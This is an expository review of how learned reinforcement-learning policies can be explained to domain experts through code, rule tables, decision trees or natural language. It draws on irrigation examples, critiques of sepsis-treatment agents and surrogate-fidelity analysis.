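# Explaining Learned Agent Policies to Domain Experts: Code, Rules or Natural Language

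## Learned policies, their readers, and what consistency means

A learned policy is the mapping from situations to actions that a computer agent acquires through training. Such policies steer simulated robots, play video games and, in research settings, recommend drug doses for intensive-care patients. Many are neural networks, and a person who looks at the network's numbers learns almost nothing about how the agent will behave. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning therefore restate policies in forms that people can inspect: program code, rules (including tables and decision trees), natural language, or demonstrations of the agent at work. Many domain experts, such as doctors, air traffic controllers and process engineers, know what sensible behaviour looks like in a task but do not read code. Empirical studies are needed to determine which format lets them judge a policy, and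 with how much mental effort.

### How an agent comes by its policy

Reinforcement learning is trial and error with a score. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment answers with a number, the reward, and with a new state. For an irrigation controller the state might consist of the soil's moisture and the rain forecast, the action might be a number of millimetres of water, and the reward might be the day's crop growth minus the cost of the water. A policy, written π, assigns an action to every state:

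π(s) = a

Such a policy is deterministic. A stochastic policy instead assigns a probability to each action, written π(a | s), so the same state can lead to different actions.

Training pushes the policy towards a high total reward over time. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, write the quantity to maximise as

J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

where E stands for the average over many runs and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. One standard way to get there is Q-learning, which Saulières (2026) describes in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in state s. After each step it compares the old estimate with the reward r it has just received plus the best estimate for the new state s′, and corrects the old figure by a fraction α of the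 difference:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The policy follows from the estimates: in each state, take the action with the highest one. When there are too many states to list, a neural network supplies the estimates. Nobody at any point writes "give dry soil 10 mm". The developer writes the reward, and whatever rule the agent ends up following is the residue of a great many small corrections.

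A learned policy can score highly without being sensible, because the reward may leave out something that matters. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, trace the need for explanation to this incompleteness. Their example is a clinical system that optimises cholesterol control without considering whether patients will stick to the treatment. An explanation gives people a chance to notice such omissions.

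### Developers, domain experts and lay readers

A developer builds or trains the agent but need not know the professional standards of the task. A domain expert is trained in the task but need not know programming or machine learning. A lay reader, usually a study participant, has neither kind of training. One person can be both developer and expert. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, make a similar distinction but divide technical readers into data scientists and data analysts. They describe engineers as able to read performance metrics and feature-importance plots easily but lacking the context behind operational decisions. Clinicians and road-safety managers, in their account, have that context but are less familiar with the statistics.

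Readers also differ in what they can do with an explanation. A developer can retrain the agent. End-users who are not AI experts cannot change the policy, as *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) points out, but they can change the agent's surroundings or their own behaviour once they know what the agent responds to. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) adds that an explanation designed for debugging may help a researcher but not an end-user deciding how far to trust the agent.

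Experiments with these groups do not provide equally strong evidence. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish studies in which domain experts do the real task, or part of it, from studies in which lay people do a simplified one. Lay participants cost less and are easier to recruit in large numbers, but their results apply to a doctor or a controller only if the simplified task keeps the essentials of the original. Much of the literature has neither kind of evidence. Of the 238 works on explainable reinforcement learning that Saulières counted, 55 tested their method in a user study.

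### What researchers measure

An explanation of a learned policy can be global, describing the whole policy, or local, accounting for one action in one state. Saulières found 176 works on the policy as a whole, 90 on single actions and only 13 on sequences of actions. A local explanation is not enough to judge consistency, because inconsistency is a relation between at least two decisions.

Some global explanations are the policy itself, when the developer has trained it as a set of rules. Others are surrogates, simpler models that researchers fit to the agent's recorded actions and show in its place. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) defines a surrogate's fidelity as the percentage of states in which it and the original policy output the same action. This percentage depends on which states are counted. Qian and colleagues fit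 their surrogates to the states that the trained agent visits, which keeps the surrogates close to everyday behaviour. In such a sample, a situation the agent seldom meets has little effect on the fidelity score, even if it is the one an expert would worry about.

Simulatability is how well a reader can predict the agent's actions from an explanation, so it depends on both the explanation and the reader. In the test that Doshi-Velez and Kim call forward simulation, a participant gets an explanation and an input and has to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In the notation of Gyevnar and Towers, the user tries to predict π(s) from the state s and an explanation E. They note that participants can sometimes guess, and that because an agent may take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal, predicting the next one may show little understanding of the overall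 strategy. One remedy for guessing is to subtract a baseline. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) does this with software instead of people. One program learns to predict a model's outputs with explanations, another learns without them, and the difference in their accuracy measures the explanations' contribution.

When the explanation is a surrogate, a reader can predict the surrogate's output perfectly and still mispredict the agent wherever the two disagree. The SILVER study, for example, showed participants states from the video game MsPacman together with a decision tree, and marked an answer as correct if it matched the tree's output. Simulatability measured this way has to be interpreted alongside the surrogate's fidelity to the agent.

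Cognitive load is the mental effort that a task demands. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which predates Saulières's survey of the same main title, says it is hard to measure but invaluable to assess. Response time is the easiest proxy to collect, but Gyevnar and Towers describe it as very noisy. The usual questionnaire is NASA-TLX, which Hart and Staveland developed in 1988. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) lists its six components of workload as mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand, effort, performance and frustration.

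Explanations that improve accuracy can also increase workload. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026), a study of tools for cybersecurity analysts, counterfactual explanations (accounts of what would have to change for the output to change) improved accuracy but took extra time and drew the highest workload ratings on the NASA-TLX scale. Natural-language explanations led to the fastest decisions, but novices showed signs of over-trust. Complete information can also overwhelm people. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) reports that this happened with complex policies when earlier researchers gave people an agent's numerical rewards and costs directly.

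### Three senses of a consistent policy

Calling a policy "consistent" can mean at least three things: that it treats like cases alike, that its steps do not undo each other over time, or that it fits the standards of the domain. This working division does not come from any of the works named here, though control engineers have closely related concepts for parts of it.

Treating like cases alike resembles what control engineers call spatial smoothness. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines this as low sensitivity of the policy to small changes in the state. If two states differ only by a small fluctuation in a sensor reading, the actions should hardly differ. But numerical distance between states is only a proxy for likeness, and deciding which cases are alike takes knowledge of the task. A doctor may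 rightly treat two patients differently because one of them is just over a threshold, and two patients with very different charts may need the same drug.

Steadiness over time corresponds to temporal smoothness. According to *DAMPER* (2026), a learned policy may change its action sharply from one step to the next even when the state has barely changed. The standard remedy penalizes the average of ‖π(s′) − π(s)‖² over consecutive states s and s′ during training. *ZAPS-DA* (2026) describes policies that reach high task reward and yet "produce temporally inconsistent action sequences", and attributes this to training methods that evaluate each state-action pair separately, without linking one action to the next. In a vehicle, the steering command then jitters around its average, which wears out the actuators and makes passengers uncomfortable.

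These two properties are mathematically related. Suppose states u and v can both lead to the same next state s′. If the actions at u and v are both close to the action at s′, they must also be close to each other. Ahn and colleagues prove that, on average, the squared difference between the actions at two such states is at most twice the squared difference between consecutive actions. The proof covers only states that share a next state, but their experiments support the hypothesis that neighbouring states often do. With their penalty, the oscillation score of a simulated walking robot called Ant fell from 1.464 to 0.127 under one training algorithm, while its average return rose from 1,411 to 2,973. *DAMPER* reduced oscillation in all 12 combinations of task and algorithm it covers, but several of the locomotion tasks showed a clear trade-off with reward.

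Neither property guarantees that a policy meets the standards of its domain. An irrigation controller that never waters anything treats all cases alike and never reverses itself, but the crop dies. Standards can also define what counts as steady. *ICU-Sepsis* (2024), which presents a simulated treatment task built from hospital data, gives the example of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Clinicians change the dose gradually because an abrupt change can cause hypertension or a disturbed heart rhythm. A policy based only on the patient's current state may make many sudden changes and so depart from accepted practice. Deciding which changes are too sudden requires clinical knowledge that a smoothness score doesn't contain. Treatment standards also change, so a policy that stays the same can stop meeting them.

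All three are properties of the policy, whereas fidelity is a property of an explanation, and confusing the two leads to errors in both directions. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, a master's seminar project, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) trained a neural network to balance a pole on a cart and then fitted a decision tree to it. The tree kept the pole up for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes, but it switched rapidly between pushing in opposite directions where the network applied smooth, damped forces. A reader who mistook the tree for the policy would report a fault that the policy does not have. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes the opposite case, a hypothetical language model that refuses a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb". That policy is poor, but an accurate statement of it is a good explanation because it lets a reader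 foresee where the model will refuse too much or too little.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) mention the Co-12 framework, which uses "consistency" differently, as one of twelve properties that an explanation should have. In this section, the word refers to the policy.

### One policy in three formats

The following example is invented. An irrigation policy distinguishes two kinds of soil, dry and wetter, and two forecasts, rain likely and rain unlikely. As code, it looks like this:

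```
if soil == "dry":
    if rain == "unlikely":
        water_mm = 10
    else:
        water_mm = 2
else:
    if rain == "unlikely":
        water_mm = 12
    else:
        water_mm = 0
```

As a table of rules:

| Rain forecast | Soil | Water |
|---|---|---|
| unlikely | dry | 10 mm |
| unlikely | wetter | 12 mm |
| likely | dry | 2 mm |
| likely | wetter | 0 mm |

A language model might summarise a log of the controller's behaviour in one sentence: "It waters more when rain is unlikely."

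A grower who reads the table sees at once that, when no rain is expected, the policy gives wetter soil more water (12 mm) than dry soil (10 mm). This breaks the domain standard that drier soil should get more water, but it would barely affect a smoothness score because the two amounts differ by only 2 mm. The fault can also compound, because if 10 mm is enough to move a field from dry to wetter, the policy adds another 12 mm on a second rainless day.

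The code contains the same four numbers, but to find the fault in it, the grower has to know that the outer "else" means wetter soil and then compare two numbers from separate branches. Part of the table's advantage comes from the order of its rows. If the table were sorted by soil, the 10 and the 12 would be two rows apart, and if the code tested the forecast first, they would be closer together. An experiment that compares code with tables has to keep the cases in the same order to isolate the effect of format.

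The sentence is true, since 10 mm is more than 2 mm and 12 mm is more than 0 mm. But it compares only forecasts, not soils, so a reader can't see the policy's fault from it. A grower would probably make the ordinary assumption that dry soil gets more water. On a simulatability test, this reader would correctly answer which forecast brings more water but would be wrong about which soil gets more on a rainless day. The problem is what the summary left out, not the use of natural language. An equally ordinary sentence would make the fault clear: "When rain is unlikely, it gives wetter soil 12 mm and dry soil 10 mm."

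Rules that come from a surrogate can also hide the fault. Suppose the surrogate gives 8 mm to wetter soil when rain is unlikely and agrees with the policy everywhere else. The grower sees 10, 8, 2 and 0 mm and finds nothing wrong. Fidelity is 75 per cent across the four states. If wetter soil and a dry forecast coincide on only one day in twenty, fidelity over the controller's log is 95 per cent, and the other 5 per cent are the days when the fault occurs.

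A complete table is easy to read when there are only four states. With ten two-valued readings instead of two, the table would have 1,024 rows, and the grower would need a summary.

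## Why the developer is often not the right person to check a policy

The irrigation table wrongly gives more water to wetter soil. Only a reader who knows what a crop needs would notice this, and a developer may not know. The argument for having a domain expert check the policy assumes that a reward is only a proxy for good practice, and that part of the standard for good practice is tacit knowledge held by practitioners. If both are true, a developer who confirms that a policy earns a high reward has not shown that it is sensible.

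### Reward as a proxy

A developer writes a reward with certain situations in mind, and the agent later encounters different ones. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) therefore treats a reward function as an observation about what the designer wants, to be interpreted in the context of the original situations. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects cases of agents exploiting flaws in their objectives, concludes that most reward functions have loopholes and that developers should distrust a new one even after extensive experiments.

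In practice, developers fix the reward loopholes they notice. In the 2021 study *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, all eight research teams that shared how they design rewards for self-driving cars had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent learned a satisfactory policy. The developers themselves decide when a policy is satisfactory. Their judgment may be good enough for driving, since many developers drive, but few have treated patients in intensive care, so they are less equipped to judge a treatment policy.

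Rewards are also harder to write in medicine. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) describes problems with the usual measures. Mortality matters but gives the agent very sparse feedback, length of stay can reward sending patients home too early, and adherence can ignore whether the treatment works. Developers can combine several measures, but choosing the weights requires non-technical judgements about severity and trade-offs. A large penalty does not prohibit an action either, because the agent will incur the penalty whenever it gains enough reward elsewhere.

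### A partly tacit standard

A developer may not find the missing standard in written guidelines. An ethnographic study of British general practice by Gabbay and le May found that doctors rarely consulted guidelines directly and relied instead on "mindlines", shared tacit guidelines that they had absorbed from training, colleagues, patients and their own experience. *10 years of mindlines* (Wieringa and Greenhalgh, 2015) reviewed 340 publications that followed that study.

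A developer who has both the guidelines and the patient records still lacks something the doctor used. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* points out that electronic records omit clinician gestalt, the doctor's overall impression of a patient, and that this omission may bias what an agent learns from them.

According to *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), a novice evaluating an AI system's answer to a medical question might attend to its tone or length, while a clinician checks whether the answer gets the urgency right, separates established treatments from contested ones and is as confident as the evidence warrants. A clinician can recognise a violation in a particular case without being able to write all these criteria down as a complete rule, so showing experts a policy can work where asking them for a specification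 fails.

### Sepsis policies that scored well

Sepsis is a disordered reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. Doctors support the patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors and adjust the doses as the patient's condition changes. In 2018 Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, presented an agent that had learned such doses from hospital records. Their AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 states and divides time into four-hour steps. At each step it chooses among 25 actions, which combine five levels of fluids with five levels of vasopressors. The reward is +100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −100 if the patient has died. Leaving discounting aside, if a fraction m of patients dies, the average reward is

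100(1 − m) − 100m = 100 − 200m

so a mortality of 40 per cent gives a score of 20, and a mortality of 30 per cent gives 40.

The AI Clinician, a learned policy for treating sepsis, scored much higher than the doctors, but in most of the repeated runs so did a policy of giving no drugs to anybody. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, took this as a sign that something was wrong and rebuilt the agent from its published description. They used one-hour steps and 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors. Their best policy scored 40, against roughly 15 to 20 for the doctors. They then plotted its advice for one patient next to the doses the doctors had given. The policy advised no treatment during several hours when the patient's mean arterial pressure was below the recommended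 65 mm Hg.

Jeter and colleagues blame the scoring method as well as the agent. The score came from importance sampling, which weights each past patient by how closely the doctors' actions match the policy's. Patients whom the doctors treated differently get almost no weight. In an extreme hypothetical case, 60 patients are mildly ill and survive without drugs, while 40 are gravely ill and die despite receiving them. A policy that never gives drugs matches the doctors only on the 60 survivors. If the estimate averages over matching patients, the policy's estimated mortality is zero, even though it would give no drugs to the 40 gravely ill patients.

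This was a reproduction with different patients and time steps, so the original may not share all its faults. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) published further details of their method the following month in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) stayed closer to the original in *Trajectory Inspection*, using its released code, four-hour time steps and hospital database, with 20,090 admissions. They looked for states in which the policy's advice was far more aggressive than usual care, used the agent's model to simulate how the patients would fare, and compared the results with the medical notes.

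One patient was recovering well from heart surgery, and doctors most often gave patients in her state no vasopressors and 30 ml of fluid, about enough to keep the drip open. The policy recommended 848 ml and a vasopressor, which would probably have raised her risk of fluid in the lungs. In the simulations, patients also left intensive care while still on vasopressors, whereas doctors would first wean them off the drug and monitor them. A second patient, who had advanced lung cancer, had died of respiratory failure, but in every simulation he survived on fluids and vasopressors.

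*How Consistent Are Clinicians* (Park, Sivaraman and Perer, 2024) describes the same gap across this line of research: retrospective scores indicate lower mortality, but studies with clinicians, such as *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), suggest the recommendations are often spurious.

### Objection: experts disagree

If doctors disagree with each other, it is unclear what standard they hold. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023), 11 intensive-care consultants from one Glasgow hospital rated the severity of the same 60 cases on a five-point scale. Their agreement was only fair, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.383, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers found no "super expert" whose ratings could safely replace the others', and models trained on the majority vote did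 consistently worse than the best alternative.

Treatment also varies, but the variation may matter less than it seems. Park and colleagues tested this on hourly records of 33,779 patients, training 81 models to predict how a patient's severity score would change over the next 6, 12 or 18 hours. Some models received the patient's state and the doctors' doses, some only the state, and some only the doses. If differences in treatment had measurable effects, knowing the doses should have improved the predictions, but it hardly did. Replacing the true doses with zeros, or with doses shuffled between cases, changed the typical error by at most 0.1 standard deviations. Separate models could not predict the doses well from the patient's state, so doctors did vary in what they gave.

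Park and colleagues suggest that a range of doses has similar effects in a given patient. They also allow that their models may have failed to make use of the doses, or that filling in missing data made the cases look more alike than they were. If the first explanation is right, much of the disagreement between doctors is over doses that are all acceptable. Past records would then contain little information about which of those doses is best, which weakens the developer's score more than the doctor's judgement.

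Experts who disagree about the best action can still agree on what to rule out. Of the past patients in Ji and colleagues' training data who left intensive care and survived, only 4.9 per cent were on vasopressors in their last recorded step, and some of those entries may be artefacts of the four-hour steps. In the agent's simulations the figure was 52.8 per cent. Consultants can call that a fault even if they disagree about the finer points of treatment. Closer calls need more than one expert, and any disagreement between them should be recorded. Leaving the decision to the developer would not remove the disagreement, since whoever picks the reward or the training labels takes a side.

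Domain experts can't check every part of a policy equally well. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* cites a 1992 argument by the psychologist James Shanteau that experts are most competent where problems can be broken into parts, standards are verifiable and feedback is regular. A doctor sees blood pressure respond within minutes but may never learn whether a different dose would have saved a patient. Experts' objections to errors with quick, visible effects therefore deserve more weight than their opinions about errors whose effects they may never see.

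### Objection: experts may reject what is new and right

Komorowski and colleagues trained their agent partly because evidence suggested that the way doctors used fluids and vasopressors was harming some patients. If so, a policy that doctors always approved of would repeat their mistakes. Tacit standards can be wrong. Wieringa and Greenhalgh describe research in Tanzania, where clinicians diagnosed malaria too often because they shared the beliefs that it was easier to diagnose than the alternatives, more acceptable as a diagnosis, and indefensible to miss. Those clinicians might well have rejected a better policy for diagnosing fever.

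OVISS, a 2025 study that trained a policy to time the start of vasopressin, a vasopressor, in septic shock, may be a more recent example of a useful surprise. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians who read such studies, reports that it covered more than 14,000 patients and projected lower mortality, with an odds ratio of 0.81. But the projection comes from past records, and the guide uses an E-value of 1.46 to show how fragile such an estimate can be. An unrecorded factor associated with both the treatment and the outcome by a risk ratio of 1.46 each could account for the whole effect. A doctor's unrecorded impression of how sick a patient is could be such a factor.

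So neither an expert's rejection nor a high score should settle whether a policy is good. A rejection is most useful when it gives a reason that others can check, such as "this would put fluid in her lungs" rather than "we don't do that here." If the reason is not enough to decide, someone has to test the policy prospectively, which rarely happens. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reviewed 50 healthcare studies in which agents learned from existing records. Three had tried the policy in a prospective human trial and two in a simulator. The other 45 relied on past data alone. Some researchers now word their claims accordingly. For example, *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* presents its learned policy as "hypothesis generating" and not as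 a causal treatment rule.

### Objection: developers see faults that experts cannot

A developer can still catch errors that a domain expert would miss. Suppose an irrigation program first stops and returns 0 mm whenever soil moisture is above 30 per cent, and a later line opens a drain when moisture is above 40 per cent. A grower would approve of both lines, but a developer would notice that the drain never opens, because the program has already stopped whenever moisture is above 40 per cent.

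Faults in the training data are even harder for an expert to see. When researchers average a patient's measurements and treatments over the same four hours, measurements taken after a dose end up in the state that supposedly led to it. Researchers usually fix this by taking the measurements from the preceding window, but Frost and colleagues show that this creates a different error. If a nurse measures high glucose at 1:10 and raises the insulin at 1:24, the processed record places the glucose reading after the insulin, as though the drug had caused it. In real intensive-care data, this reversal affected more than 70 per cent of such pairs.

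Frost and colleagues then tested the effect of averaging data over time on 30 virtual diabetes patients. Agents trained on four-hour averages did worse than the simulated clinician whose decisions they had learned from, and up to 60 per cent worse than agents trained on the unprocessed data. A retrospective evaluation on the averaged data predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the agents achieved. A doctor reading the finished policy might find some doses odd but could not trace them to this cause. Developers could, but they may not look for it. In the review, 43 of the 50 studies had used data resampled in time.

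### A division of labour

Ji and colleagues' study is a good example of how to combine the two kinds of knowledge. It used clinical review to find symptoms of problems and data analysis to find their probable causes.

The simulated patients left intensive care too soon. The original researchers had cut every record off after 20 steps and assigned the patient's eventual survival or death to the last step, so the model learned that a critically ill patient's stay might end at any moment. The follow-up by Komorowski and colleagues had checked the model's fit against the average length of stay, but the mismatch was clear only in the full distribution of lengths.

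The policy's large vasopressor doses probably came from tiny samples. In the heart-surgery patient's state, the action the policy chose occurred six times in the training data, and all six patients survived. The common action had 148 survivors and 13 deaths. With survival scored as +100 and death as −100, the rare action averages 100 and the common one about 84, so the agent chooses the rare one. But if both actions had the same true survival rate of 92 per cent, six survivals out of six would still happen about 60 per cent of the time. A developer can do this calculation without medical training, but had no reason to look at that state among the 750.

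Zhao's evidence ladder shows where each person is needed. It has six stages between a learned policy and a trustworthy intervention, and higher stages depend on lower ones. The last column below is an addition to Zhao's scheme.

| Rung | Question | Who has to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Do the states, actions and reward reflect real care? | Expert, with a developer to encode the answer |
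| Identification | Can past data support the comparison? | Developer, with an expert to name what the records omit |
| Estimation | Does the policy improve expected outcomes? | Developer |
| Stress testing | Does it survive plausible changes? | Expert to choose the changes, developer to run the tests |
| Prospective study | Does it help in actual work? | Practitioners who use it, under a trial design |
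| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last after deployment? | Both |

Checking whether a policy makes sense falls mainly under formulation and stress testing, but domain experts can't do it unaided. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an ethnographic study, domain experts who helped to design evaluation criteria often struggled because they knew little about AI. Repairs also need a developer. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) conjectures that editing a reward by hand requires reinforcement learning expertise that many domain experts lack. The expert's role is to say what is wrong and why, which first requires an explanation of the policy that a non-programmer can understand.

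### When developers write the explanation

The developer is the obvious person to write such an account. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Omar and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in two experiments with 194 participants. The "policy" in their title is a written requirement for developers, so "guideline" is a clearer word. Participants received a trained model that uses a photograph of the eye and the patient's age and gender to grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, on a scale from 0 to 4. In the scenario, nurses or volunteers would use the device in mobile clinics and patients' homes. Each participant spent about eight hours writing a general explanation of the system and an explanation of a single diagnosis.

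The first experiment varied the guideline's length and its stated purpose. The short version was one sentence asking for plain-language documentation, and the long version added a list of specific requirements. Participants assessed their own compliance. In the second experiment, everyone received the long list, and graders judged whether they had followed it.

| Experiment | Stated purpose | Guideline | Participants |
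|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Short | 17 |
| 1 | None | Long | 20 |
| 1 | Human–AI collaboration | Short | 24 |
| 1 | Human–AI collaboration | Long | 17 |
| 1 | Dignity of individuals | Short | 26 |
| 1 | Dignity of individuals | Long | 20 |
| 2 | Collaboration for nurses, dignity for patients | Long, enforced by grading | 70 |

Neither the guideline's length nor its purpose made much difference. A companion analysis, *The Balancing Act of Policies in Developing Machine Learning Explanations* (2025), found that 58 per cent of developers given the short guideline claimed that their explanation served its purpose, compared with 28 per cent of those given the long one. These claims are poor evidence of quality, since participants often reported compliance where Nahar and colleagues found none.

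Enforcement raised compliance with almost every requirement, but not always to a high level. Even when graded, only 20 per cent properly reported which personal data the system had used, and 47.1 per cent explained how to report misuse or harm. Nahar and colleagues judged that 88 per cent of all solutions would probably be inscrutable to readers without machine-learning expertise. Participants wrote about "kappa" and "confusion matrix" where a nurse would expect sensitivity and specificity. Nearly all the explanations of single diagnoses in the first experiment marked regions of the eye image, often with no indication of what the marks meant. One participant printed a row of numerical pixel scores. Two-thirds left out the wider setting, such as what a patient should do next. Of the four kinds of failure, enforcement significantly reduced only this one, mainly in the general explanations.

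The guideline required an eighth-grade reading level for untrained readers. Only four explanations of single diagnoses met it, and no participant met it in both documents. The test is harsh because the Flesch-Kincaid formula penalises long words, including the name of the disease. Nahar and colleagues praise one explanation that begins "Your eye scan shows proliferative diabetic retinopathy, a serious condition", a sentence that scores at about grade 18. The finding about machine-learning jargon is stronger evidence that participants were writing for people like themselves. Many noticed that plain language was hard to write, but they rarely mentioned how hard it was to know what a nurse or patient would want to know. One objected that "Engineers should be spending more time working on actual systems".

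The participants were graduate students on a software and machine-learning course. Most had some work, internship or research experience, but they had no medical training and no access to clinicians, whom a company's developers might be able to consult. The researchers, not nurses or patients, judged the explanations. The effect of enforcement is also less certain because the comparison was not randomised. The second experiment took place in a different semester, and its participants were told who their readers were, which the first experiment had left open. The device is also a classifier that grades one image at a time. A developer explaining a sequential policy would also have to convey how its decisions follow from one another, which these experiments did not require.

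## Policies written as code or rules

An expert who can read a policy does not have to rely on a developer's account of it. Developers can train a policy in readable form from the start, as a program, a tree or a set of rules, or fit a readable surrogate to a neural network. Saulières's *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* counts 54 works that train an interpretable policy directly and 34 that fit a surrogate, half of them using decision trees. An expert who checks only a surrogate may miss an error in the agent, because the surrogate may behave differently from the agent where the error occurs.

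### Training a readable policy directly

A decision tree has a test at each branching point and an action at each leaf. Yes-or-no tests are awkward to train because a slight shift in a threshold usually changes no decision, so the training algorithm has no signal for which way to move it. Differentiable decision trees avoid this problem by making every test soft. *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs* (Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao, 2021) lists them among the interpretable approaches.

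Take an invented tree with a single test that balances a pole on a cart. Let x₁ be the pole's lean to the right and x₂ the speed at which it is swinging to the right. The soft test computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ − c))

and sends the state down one branch with weight p and down the other with weight 1 − p. Each leaf holds a probability for every action, and the policy is the weighted average of the leaves. In a deeper tree, a leaf's weight is the product of the weights along its path. Every number in the tree now has a smooth effect on the agent's actions, so the usual training methods for neural networks can adjust all of them to raise the reward.

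The trained tree is still hard to read because each test mixes all the readings. To make it discrete, the developer keeps only the reading with the largest weight in each test (the readings have to be on comparable scales), replaces the soft test with a threshold, and keeps only the most likely action at each leaf. For example, if training ends with w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0.8 and c = 0, and a high p leads to a push to the right, the discrete tree is "if the pole leans right, push right; otherwise push left".

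The two trees usually agree. If the pole leans right by 0.1 while swinging back to the left at 0.5, however, the exponent's sum is 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 and p is about 0.43, so the soft tree favours a push to the left but the discrete tree pushes right. The discrete tree is a new policy, so the developer has to measure the reward again and deploy the discrete tree instead of the soft one.

Other methods search through possible programs. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, do this for job-shop scheduling, where a factory decides which job each machine takes next. Their method, ProRL, builds policies from if-else statements. Each branch ends in a dispatching rule that factories already use, such as taking the job with the shortest processing time. An outer search changes the program's structure by replacing a branch or a rule, and an inner search tunes the numbers in the conditions.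 The best program goes into the next round. On large problems, the resulting programs came close to or beat a conventional solver with a one-hour time limit.

One of the programs that ProRL found chooses among three dispatching rules, all of which a production planner would know. The conditions are harder to follow. The first is

1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0

where AM and AO are the shares of machines and operations available, and LD, JD and ST measure the balance of machine load, remaining job times and shortest remaining operation times. Suppose all five measures stand at 0.5. The left side is 0.235, so the program picks the job with the most work remaining. If ST alone rises to 0.7, the left side falls to −0.133, the program's second condition holds instead, and it picks the job with the fewest operations remaining, which will often be the opposite choice.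 A planner might consider the two situations alike, but has to do the arithmetic to discover that the program doesn't. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, cite user studies in which people found decision trees easier to understand than models with equations in them.

### Fitting a tree to a neural policy

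Kohler and colleagues also set out the standard way to obtain a surrogate, which is to have a simple model imitate the network:

1. Run the neural policy and record the states it visits, with its action in each.
2. Fit a decision tree to these pairs, as in any classification problem.
3. Run the tree in the environment. Its mistakes lead it into states that the network rarely visits. Record those states too, with the action the network would have taken there.
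4. Add the new pairs to the old ones, fit a new tree, and repeat.

Stopping after the second step is called behaviour cloning, and the full loop is called DAgger. Kohler and colleagues fitted roughly 40,000 small policies this way, including trees, linear formulas and small networks. DAgger did better than cloning on simple control tasks and simulated robots. The imitations almost always earned as much reward as the original network on the simple tasks, but on average they earned less on the robots and Atari games.

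A variant, Q-DAgger, gives each state a weight of

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the network's estimate of the future reward from state s and the minimum runs over the available actions. If all actions are about equally good, the weight is close to zero, and the tree can afford to get that state wrong.

### How a fault disappears at 95 per cent fidelity

The irrigation surrogate that hid the controller's fault could still reach 95 per cent fidelity, and the same can happen with any fault in a rarely visited branch. If d(s) is the share of its time that the agent spends in state s, a surrogate π̂ has fidelity

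F = Σ d(s) · 1[π(s) = π̂(s)]

where the bracket counts as 1 if the two actions agree and 0 if they differ. Erasing a branch that covers 5 per cent of visited states therefore costs a surrogate only 0.05. A tree with a limited number of leaves has to leave some distinctions out, and a distinction that affects so few states is an obvious one to drop.

Suppose one surrogate omits a faulty branch covering 5 per cent of states and copies everything else correctly, while another reproduces the fault but makes harmless errors in 8 per cent of states elsewhere. Their fidelities are 95 and 92 per cent, so a developer who selects by fidelity would show the expert the surrogate that omits the fault. Requiring higher fidelity helps only with common faults. A surrogate's fidelity must exceed 1 − ε to rule out the omission of an entire branch covering a share ε of states. For a situation that arises once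 in a thousand steps, fidelity must exceed 99.9 per cent.

Q-DAgger's weights give only partial protection. They give more influence in the tree's training to states where, by the network's estimates, the choice of action matters a great deal. If the fault arose because the network wrongly assigns equal value to all actions in a state, that state's weight is near zero.

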